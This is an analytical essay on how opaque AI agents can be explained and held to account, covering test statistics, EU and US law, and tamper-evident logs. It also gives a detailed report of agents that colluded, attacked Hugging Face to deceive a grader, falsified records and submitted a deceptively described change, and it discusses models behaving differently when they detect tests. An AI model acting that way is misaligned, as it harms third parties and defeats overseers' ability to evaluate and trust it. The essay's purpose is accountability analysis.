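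Their other argument is about networks whose internal quantities have no meaning that people can put into words. They imagine an image classifier that detects dogs by combining pixel values $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ into a quantity such as

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that, for Dennett, attributing a belief to a system is legitimate only if doing so helps predict its behaviour. A simplified description may sound sensible without helping to predict what the system will do.

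Language models make it much easier to suggest what an agent believes, since they produce sentences about things like missing invoices. But Dennett's requirement still applies, so "The agent withheld payment because it believed the file was incomplete" is a useful explanation only if the agent usually pays when the file is complete and treats equally incomplete files alike. Even this everyday kind of explanation therefore needs evidence from tests, which the insurer can get by running the agent on altered files.

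In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are. But he argues that human opacity is less dangerous, because the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar from person to person. He says AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may discriminate in new ways. Hill probably overstates how alike and how safe people are, but his point helps explain why a short test can tell us a lot about a person. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour, and can assume that someone who stops for pedestrians in the morning will still recognise them in the afternoon. We have much less experience of how a new agent's abilities fit together than we have with people, so its tests have to cover much more.

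### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the insurer tests its agent on $n$ old claims and finds no failures. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent fails on any one claim. If the trials are independent, the probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

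After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show this. At a rate of 0.1%, the agent would fail about 1,000 times in a million claims. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, the insurer would need about three million trials without a failure. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

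Whether 1,000 failures are tolerable depends on how much harm each one causes. The insurer may reasonably accept them if each delays a £200 payment by a day, especially if its human staff make more mistakes, but it may not if each leaves a family unable to repair their only home.

An overall error rate can also hide what happens to a small group. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 test files come from the claimant's postcode. Even if the agent handles all 30 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for her postcode is about 10%. The insurer can test more files from there, but only if it suspects that postcodes matter. It might never think to check whether people's spelling or the age of their house affects how the agent treats them. An explanation, even an uncertain one, could suggest which groups to test.

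The calculation also assumes that the insurer can recognise a failure. The insurer would probably compare the agent's decisions with those its staff made on the same files. If the staff had been harsher towards some districts, an agent that copied them would get a perfect score. Zerilli and colleagues describe the same problem in tools that predict reoffending, which may learn from records shaped by discriminatory policing.

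### What changes between the test and the job

The $3/n$ rule holds only if the trials are independent and conditions in use match those in the test. Repeating the same scenarios weakens independence. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 different claims, each run 30 times, and the agent either always handles a given claim correctly or always fails on it. The repeat runs then add no information, so the insurer has only 100 independent trials. The bound is 3%, or up to 30,000 failures in a million.

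Failures in use may also be linked. If the insurer runs a thousand copies of the same agent, an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, whereas a thousand human claims handlers make different mistakes and may notice each other's. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million claims produce 1,000 wrong decisions, whether they are spread out over time or all made in one morning after a software update. The second case could overwhelm the staff who correct mistakes.

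An agent that tested well can become unreliable when conditions change, even if the agent stays the same. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that diagnoses cancer and has correctly learned that patients from one postcode, who live near a toxic factory, are at greater risk. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may exaggerate the severity of cancer in patients from that postcode, and some of them may have surgery they don't need. Doctors would struggle to notice, because after the operation nobody can see that the tumour would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised controlled trials would reveal the overtreatment. They also point out that the comparison with aspirin is limited because aspirin always works by the same mechanism, while many algorithms change as they receive new information.

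Agents change in more ways than a diagnostic program does, because their operators keep giving them new tools and instructions. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent may behave differently when linked to other agents than when tested alone. They call for research on when a one-off certificate is enough and when an agent needs continuous checks, and on who should be able to suspend approval and what evidence should restore it. If the insurer connects its claims agent to a builder's database, its 3,000 earlier trials tested a system it no longer uses. Repeating them could be expensive, because a claims handler who needs 20 minutes to check each decision would take 1,000 hours to check 3,000.

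Unlike a drug, a language model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, such as invented names, unusually tidy documents or a payment system that sends no money. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that can do this might behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, even if nobody designed it to.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agent recognises a share $r$ of its tests and never fails on those, but fails at a rate $f$ whenever it does not recognise a test, which includes all its real work. A test then produces a failure with probability $(1-r)f$, so a clean record of $n$ trials gives

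$$f \lesssim \frac{3}{(1-r)n}$$

If the agent recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests, the bound on its failure rate in real work rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the clean record provides no bound. More trials of the same kind won't solve the problem, because the agent will recognise them too. The insurer could make its tests more realistic, or have staff check a random sample of the agent's real decisions before they take effect. Checking real decisions also helps when conditions change.

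### When test results are enough

Test results can justify letting an agent act without explanation if it performs a narrow task many times and people can easily detect and reverse its failures. For example, if an agent that sorts an insurer's incoming post sends one letter in a thousand to the wrong department, someone there can forward it, and nobody needs to know why the agent made the mistake. The insurer would still have to keep checking samples and stop the agent if errors increased. Its staff may find this difficult because the agent is usually right. Véliz and colleagues cite people's well-documented tendency to trust automated systems too much.

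The insurer cannot run enough trials to measure how often an agent takes rare but disastrous actions. Explanations might eventually help, but a strict limit on what the agent can do is more dependable. If the payment system rejects any transfer above £5,000, the insurer needs to test that limit rather than estimate how often the agent would otherwise send £10 million to the wrong account. The limit is ordinary software and much easier to understand than the agent.

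Explanations are most useful when an organisation wants to use a system in conditions where it has not been tested. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept their death rate low. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home might have sent away people who needed urgent care. More tests on the same records would not have revealed the danger, because the predictions matched the records.

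The network accurately predicted deaths under existing care, so a defender of testing can rightly say that the mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose without a new trial. But someone has to notice that the purpose is different, and knowing how the network treated asthma made this obvious. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or that doctors and machines make good decisions together. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The explanation still has to be accurate about whatever the doctor relies on it for.

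Test results are also not enough when a person has a right to contest a decision. The insurer could truthfully tell the claimant that its agent is right 99.9% of the time, but she still wouldn't know whether it was wrong about her case. To contest the decision, she needs the rule behind it and, if she suspects discrimination, the results of rerunning her file with other postcodes.

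## What laws and supervisors require to be explained

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to some of this information. If the insurance claimant and her insurer are both in an EU country, the GDPR applies to her postcode and the rest of her file. Article 22 gives her a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The insurer may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

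The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation, but in neither article. This made it unclear how much an organisation had to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has since clarified much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a phone contract.

### A refused phone contract

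An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more.

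Dun & Bradstreet lost the case in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The company still gave her no new information. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the company had already done enough, so she sued again.

The second court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. According to the expert, the company would have to disclose the personal data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, it would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had a particular reason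 to want a check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had turned her down as a poor risk.

### Procedures "actually applied"

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and what result it produced in their case. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that people can understand which of their personal data it used. The complexity of the operations does not relieve it of this duty. The judges reasoned that people need this right because they can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

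The judges did not order the company to publish its algorithm, because in their view neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. By the same reasoning, the insurer could not satisfy the claimant by sending her a language model's weights or a technical account of its internal representations. The judges suggested that, for a profile like CK's, a national court might find it enough to explain how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

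A company also cannot withhold everything by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. This procedure works well against deliberate secrecy, but it helps little when the company itself doesn't know how its system reached a decision.

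Dun & Bradstreet presumably could find out how its formula treated CK. The insurer would find this harder, because anything in the file could have affected its model's decision. An accurate list of all the personal data the model "used" would contain nearly the whole file, and the claimant would learn almost nothing from it.

Describing what would have changed the result is more promising. Since the agent's decisions can vary between runs, the insurer would have to repeat each version of the file. Suppose it runs each version 100 times, with these results:

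| Version of the file | Payments withheld |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 |
| Invoice added | 2 |
| Postcode changed to one across the city | 45 |

The insurer could truthfully tell the claimant that an invoice would almost certainly have got her paid. But that would leave out the most important result, which is that the agent also took the postcode into account. The postcode is personal data, so an explanation that reported only the invoice would be hard to reconcile with the judgment. It is unclear whether a court would accept rates from repeated runs as an explanation of one decision, because CK's case concerned a credit score with a fixed formula.

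### Decisions with a human signature

An insurer might try to escape these duties by having a claims handler approve every decision, so that none is "solely" automated. The CJEU's earlier SCHUFA ruling, from 2023, makes this risky. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score to grant or end a contract. The same principle seems to apply when a handler simply follows the agent, but a court could treat an insurer's own employee differently, because SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another.

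A record of approval may not show whether the reviewer properly considered the case. Solozobov points out that override data alone cannot distinguish a substantive human review from a ceremonial one. Working patterns might provide better evidence. A handler who approves 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to read the policy.

### The duties in the AI Act

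The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the providers that develop "high-risk" systems and the deployers that use them. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes of these logs: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to support monitoring after a system goes on sale, and to help deployers monitor how it operates. These purposes do not include explaining an individual decision to the person it affects.

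Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use them properly. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's abilities, limits and accuracy and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell people when certain high-risk systems make, or help make, decisions about them.

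The instructions Article 13 describes resemble those for a medical test, which give a doctor the test's error rates for different patients but don't explain its chemistry. Someone could still read the article as requiring an explanation of what caused an output, on the ground that nobody can really interpret the output without one.

Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

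The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated. It could therefore help someone whom Article 22 of the GDPR might not protect because a human genuinely considered their case with advice from an AI system. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR's right overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems.

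### What applies in late 2026

The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but most of the duties described above do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 along with the other main requirements for high-risk systems. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

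Many existing systems will stay exempt even then. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the preamble, a single unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Operators of AI agents often add tools or replace the underlying model. If courts count such a replacement as a significant change in design, few agents will stay exempt for long.

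It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, does not list Article 86 or its chapter among the exceptions, so read literally, the right has existed since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so a deployer could argue that no system is formally high-risk until December 2027. The deployer could also invoke the exemption for older systems, because its wording covers the whole Act.

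### Which kinds of insurance count

The home insurance claimant would gain nothing from winning that dispute. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, says that pricing for motor and property insurance is outside the category, correcting its earlier claim that general insurance pricing was covered. The claims agent also seems to fall outside the category because deciding whether to pay a claim differs from assessing a customer's risk or setting a premium. That would exclude many claims agents even at health insurers.

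The boundaries for life and health insurance are not final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), published in May, devote a section to them. According to *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary by Europe's actuarial association, the guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act.

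BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) lists insurance among the decisions that obscure algorithms make about people's lives. BEUC wants explanations that let consumers challenge decisions effectively. For a home insurance claim, that protection has to come from the GDPR or national insurance law.

The Omnibus mentions agents in a new annex, which gives them a code under "other emerging AI technologies" for organisations applying to certify high-risk systems. The code helps authorities describe what a certifier is competent to assess. It does not give the claimant a right to an explanation.

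### Specific reasons in American credit law

The United States has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender must either include them with the refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. It cannot merely cite her failure to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

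The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A lender may give a reason as short as "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or why that matters. But the lender must give the factors it actually considered, and it may not leave out a principal reason because the connection with creditworthiness seems odd.

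For a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up, the commentary describes a way to find the principal reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor, $s_j$, with the average points, $\bar{s}_j$, of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark:

$$g_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j$$

The lender gives as its reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income against an average of 35, 5 for length of employment against an average of 25, and 10 for existing debts against an average of 22. The gaps are 5, 20 and 12, so the lender names length of employment first and debts second. Each number comes directly from the calculation that produced the refusal.

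A language model does not assign separate points to each factor. A lender that used one to refuse credit could estimate each factor's influence by changing the application and running the model again, but would still have to give the applicant the actual principal reasons. These rules cover only credit, so they would not help the insurance claimant even in the United States. They are a useful precedent because they show that a legislature can require true reasons without requiring the whole calculation.

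### What supervisors ask of institutions

Bank supervisors mainly want to know whether a bank understands its own models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, established this approach in guidance issued in 2011. The guidance asked banks to document a model well enough for an outsider to understand how it operates, its assumptions and its limits. Independent reviewers were to examine the theory behind the model, monitor its use and compare its results with what later happened. A bank that rents a large language model can monitor it and compare its results with outcomes, but would struggle to examine the theory behind it, because training produced the model's methods and the bank may not even have the weights.

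*Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, finds that existing guidance on model risk mostly does not mention explainability, although requirements for documentation, validation and independent review imply it. Complex AI models may be unable to meet those requirements in full. The paper suggests that supervisors could accept less explainability in exchange for better performance, provided the institution assesses and manages the risks. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict their use or set a minimum for the calculated amount.

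In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. Humans remain accountable throughout. An insurer following this advice would focus more on who may withhold money, and when someone checks, than on how the model assessed a claim.

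The table compares what the rules require with what the claimant's case would need.

| Rule | Records | Reasons | Responsible people | The withheld home insurance payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A copy of her personal data | The procedure and principles actually applied | Someone at the insurer who can intervene | Covered if the decision is solely automated and significant |
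| AI Act, Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 | Automatic logs | Information that helps the deployer interpret outputs | Trained overseers with authority | Outside the high-risk list |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The deployer must answer | Outside the high-risk list |
| US credit law | Records of applications | Specific principal reasons | The lender must answer | Credit only |
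| US model-risk guidance of 2011 | Documentation of each model | The model's theory, assumptions and limits | The board, managers and independent reviewers | Banks only |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Monitoring of the agent | Information for users about what the agent can do | Named people who approve important actions | Voluntary, in any industry |

None of these rules expressly requires a mechanistic explanation. Most cover records, the main reasons for a decision, and people with the authority to act. The bank guidance comes closest to requiring an explanation of how a model works inside, and the Financial Stability Institute's paper considers relaxing that requirement. The law therefore only partly supports premise 2 of the argument against black-box agents. An organisation often has to say why it made a decision, but it may do so at a level a customer can understand.

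### A plausible but false reason

Even a short, simple explanation must be true. The CJEU required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and said that if the profile that led to CK's refusal differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet had given her, the company would have to explain the difference. American lenders must likewise give their actual reasons. Article 86 of the AI Act does not mention accuracy, but a court would struggle to call an explanation "meaningful" if it described the wrong cause. An insurer that sent a convincing letter blaming the invoice, knowing that the postcode was decisive, would break the GDPR's rule.

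An insurer may not know whether the reason in its letter is what caused the decision, because the model generated that reason. A lender using a scorecard can compare the reasons in its letter with the points that caused the refusal, but the insurer has no such list.

The claimant is also unlikely to catch the mistake herself. CK could show the court an obvious contradiction, because the information she received described a good customer and the operator had treated her as a bad one. But the insurance letter is consistent with the decision, because the invoice really is missing.

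The second Austrian court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. The CJEU did not make the expert's list of comparison scores a general requirement. It left disputes over protected material to authorities and courts, which can see more than the person affected. A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, so it could require the insurer to supply the file and the agent's instructions, then compare results for different postcodes. But it would first need a reason to investigate this insurer, and a single customer with a sensible-looking letter may not provide one. Similar complaints from many customers, or a routine check of payments by district, would be more likely to prompt a test.

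Solozobov distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether the process was adequate. The letter, the policy clause and a handler's approval would show only that the insurer followed a process. To test the reason in the letter, an investigator would also need the exact text the model received, the model's version and settings, and the results of every search. If the insurer did not save these at the time, or the developer has since withdrawn that version of the model, even an authority with full legal powers may be unable to find out whether the reason was true.

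## What records of an agent's actions can and cannot show

The insurer can check its letter later only if it records the agent's run as it happens. Every tool call passes through the scaffolding, which can save the exact request and reply and record which person or rule allowed the call.

A legal duty to keep logs achieves little if the logs leave out these details. Nian and colleagues imagine a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. If the insurer's log contained only "searched document store, 14:02", an investigator couldn't repeat the search and find that it had missed a misspelt file name.

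The five questions that Nian and colleagues' auditor asks depend on different evidence, as the insurance claim shows:

| What the auditor must establish | What the insurer must record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Search terms, results, the payment order | Nobody can tell why the search failed |
| The context | Blocked attempts, retries, approvals | An order that the agent reworded after a rule blocked it looks like a first attempt |
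| Whether it broke a rule | Every detail the rule mentions | Nobody can decide either way |
| Who was responsible | Who configured and called each component | Only the payment software appears |
| Whether the record is trustworthy | Protection against alteration | The insurer could have added an approval afterwards |

A single missing detail can make a rule impossible to check. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of details needed to check a rule $\pi$. If any of them is absent from every relevant step in the log $L$, then

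$$\pi(L) = \bot$$

where $\bot$ means that the log cannot settle whether the agent complied. Suppose a claims handler must approve every withheld payment, but the log records approvals without naming the approver. An auditor then can't tell whether a handler gave the approval, however many other events the log contains.

### Linking an instruction to its effects

A chronological log shows what came before an agent's action, such as sending a letter, but not which earlier steps the action depended on, so an investigator usually has to infer this. A provenance graph records these dependencies directly. Each instruction, document, model output and action is a point in the graph, with arrows leading to it from whatever went into it.

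In the insurance claim, the claim form and the insurer's instructions lead to the search request, which leads to the search result. The result leads to the model's statement that the file is incomplete, then to the payment order and the letter. An investigator could follow these links back from the letter to the failed search. The insurer could also start from a faulty document and find every decision it might have affected.

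*Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls for provenance graphs that cover the whole chain from an agent's reasoning to its actions. Such graphs are still mostly a proposal. In their review of related work, Vineis and colleagues mention one approach to explicit provenance that researchers had validated only on a proof-of-concept system.

The arrows into the language model are easy to misread because they show only what the model received. They would link both the failed search and the postcode to the payment order, even if neither affected it.

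### Protecting the record

The insurer has an obvious interest in what its log shows, so the claimant needs some assurance that nobody has changed it. The weakest protection that Nian and colleagues describe is a log to which software can add entries but from which it cannot delete them. A hash chain is stronger. It gives each entry $e_i$ a short digital fingerprint, $h_i$, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

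$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone changes the fifth entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. But anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint. The strongest level therefore adds digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the system that produced the log. Even then, an insurer that held the signing key could rewrite the log and sign it again. It would be safer to send the fingerprints regularly to an outside party, who could compare them with the log later.

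Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection that would reveal tampering. Their own tool pauses each call, checks it against the rules, and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also signs and chains the records. In a test of 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay doesn't seem to be an obstacle to such protection. The tool stopped all 48 attacks the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

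These results show that such records are practical, but the researchers tested their own tool and have not carried out a complete audit of a working system. The tool is also more reliable at recording which component acted than at recording the chain of agents and companies behind it. Detailed records create a privacy problem too, because a log of everything the model read includes the claimant's personal data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict without resolving it.

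### Turning a log into an explanation

Few people could read a long log and understand what the agent did. Vineis and colleagues' method for explaining logs uses a language model but limits what the model can add. The model first splits the agent's goal into separate requirements, such as finding out whether a file contains an invoice. It then goes through the steps and proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled and which log entries support this. Ordinary software then discards any proposal that doesn't point to a suitable entry.

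Each requirement gets three yes-or-no values at each step, recording whether the agent acted as though the requirement was settled, whether the agent's own text supported this, and whether a tool's reply supported it. If the agent treated the invoice question as settled without either kind of support, the step is labelled "ungrounded". If a search had returned the invoice but the agent still treated the question as open, the label would be "missed external evidence".

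The method is lenient toward claims supported only by the agent's own statements. If the agent never searched for an invoice but wrote that there was none, the report would label this "self grounded" and count it as consistent with the evidence. A reader would have to notice that nothing else supported the claim.

Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 logs of agents answering questions. People prepared reference reports by hand for 32 of these logs. On average, the method reproduced 82% of the reference entries, compared with 6% when the same language model filled in the whole report at once. The test was demanding, which partly explains the gap. It used the researchers' own format and counted an entry as wrong if it contained any mistake.

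The findings about plain-language summaries are more worrying for anyone who wants to ask a chatbot what an agent did. When the model summarised raw logs directly, human evaluators found 73% of its summaries reasonably complete but rejected 46% as unfaithful to the log. An AI judge was much more lenient, giving favourable overall ratings to 83% of a set of 23 such summaries, while people gave them to only 22%.

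### What a perfect log leaves open

If the insurer had a complete, signed log and an accurate explanation of it, these could show that the invoice was in the document store all along, that the search missed it because of its file name, and that a handler approved the decision eleven seconds after receiving it. The claimant could then get her money, and the insurer would know to fix the search and its approval process.

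The log still would not show whether the claimant's postcode mattered. Suppose one model ignores postcodes, while another withholds payment on incomplete files only when they come from certain districts. If both write the same reasoning trace and send the same payment order for her file, their logs are identical, and nobody could tell from the log which model the insurer was using. More detail wouldn't help, because the models differ only in how they would treat the same file with another postcode, and the log of a single run cannot show that.

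### About 1,200 agents and six days to explain them

The claims agent's record covered only a few steps. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI produced a far larger one, and outside investigators used it to try to work out why hundreds of the agents had attacked another company.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face identified roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at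 least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attempt to explain what happened. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts containing both the agents' actions and their raw reasoning traces. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

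Much of the work consisted of tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, in effect reconstructing a provenance graph after the event. The tracing revealed links that no single transcript would have shown. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments from one coordinating agent, sometimes through other agents.

### Why the agents joined the attack

Before METR's investigation, The Decoder reported that the agents' goal was to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked.

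The difference matters because many agents already had the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary published by Redwood, reports that the agents developed a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Many agents could not do this. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. The agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to find information about the scorer.

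The agents had already worked out the flags and could have passed the test by submitting them. According to their reasoning traces, they broke into Hugging Face to defeat a check that, as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented. Someone who saw only the actions might reasonably guess that the agents were stealing the answers. Their mistaken belief that the check existed explains the break-in better, provided that the traces were faithful. Establishing that requires separate experiments.

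The evidence for this motive is less clear than the conclusion suggests. METR had AI agents label the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with several labels allowed for each. The labelers found interest in the scorer in 97 cases, interest in task solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When they chose one main motive for each case, about 60% concerned the scorer and about 30% concerned solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it considers the two motives hard to separate.

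The traces also show that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents had considered reporting the behaviour to people outside the group, and that none had done so. An action log could have shown that no agent reported it, but not that hardly any had considered doing so.

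### What the investigators could not explain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors include training and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are failures in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. This framework, which is not METR's, helps show where METR's explanation is strong and where it is weak.

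METR had good evidence about context, especially the impossible tasks and the shared software system through which the agents found each other. It also identified an important cognitive error, the belief about the scorer. It could say little about how the behaviour arose in training, because the agreed terms of the investigation excluded that question. An OpenAI researcher did mention that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests.

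In July, METR called for investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and examine training data. In August, it could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR therefore had the same problem as an investigator who has only the log of the insurance claim. The traces suggest that the agents would not have attacked Hugging Face if they had known that nobody would check their transcripts, but testing that would require running them again with that information.

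### How much to trust the explanation

The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some also adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, an agent under study had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's software with an innocent description, and the AI analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first may have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

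METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out. It expects the analysis to contain other errors that nobody has found. The lenient AI judge in Vineis and colleagues' study is another reason for caution, although that study used different models and much simpler tasks.

The data were also incomplete. The investigators looked for the transcripts that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Individual actions had no timestamps, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case METR found was small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

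Signatures protect a log entry against later changes, but they do not ensure that it was true when signed. A log is therefore reliable evidence against an agent only if the agent cannot control the software that observes and records its actions.

OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotes from reasoning traces, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It also admits that its care not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Readers cannot check those decisions because they cannot see what OpenAI removed.

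### What the explanation required

Despite these limits, METR gave a substantial account of why hundreds of black-box agents took a harmful action. This counts against premise 3 if "say why" means identifying an agent's apparent aims, beliefs and circumstances. METR did not try to describe the computation inside the models.

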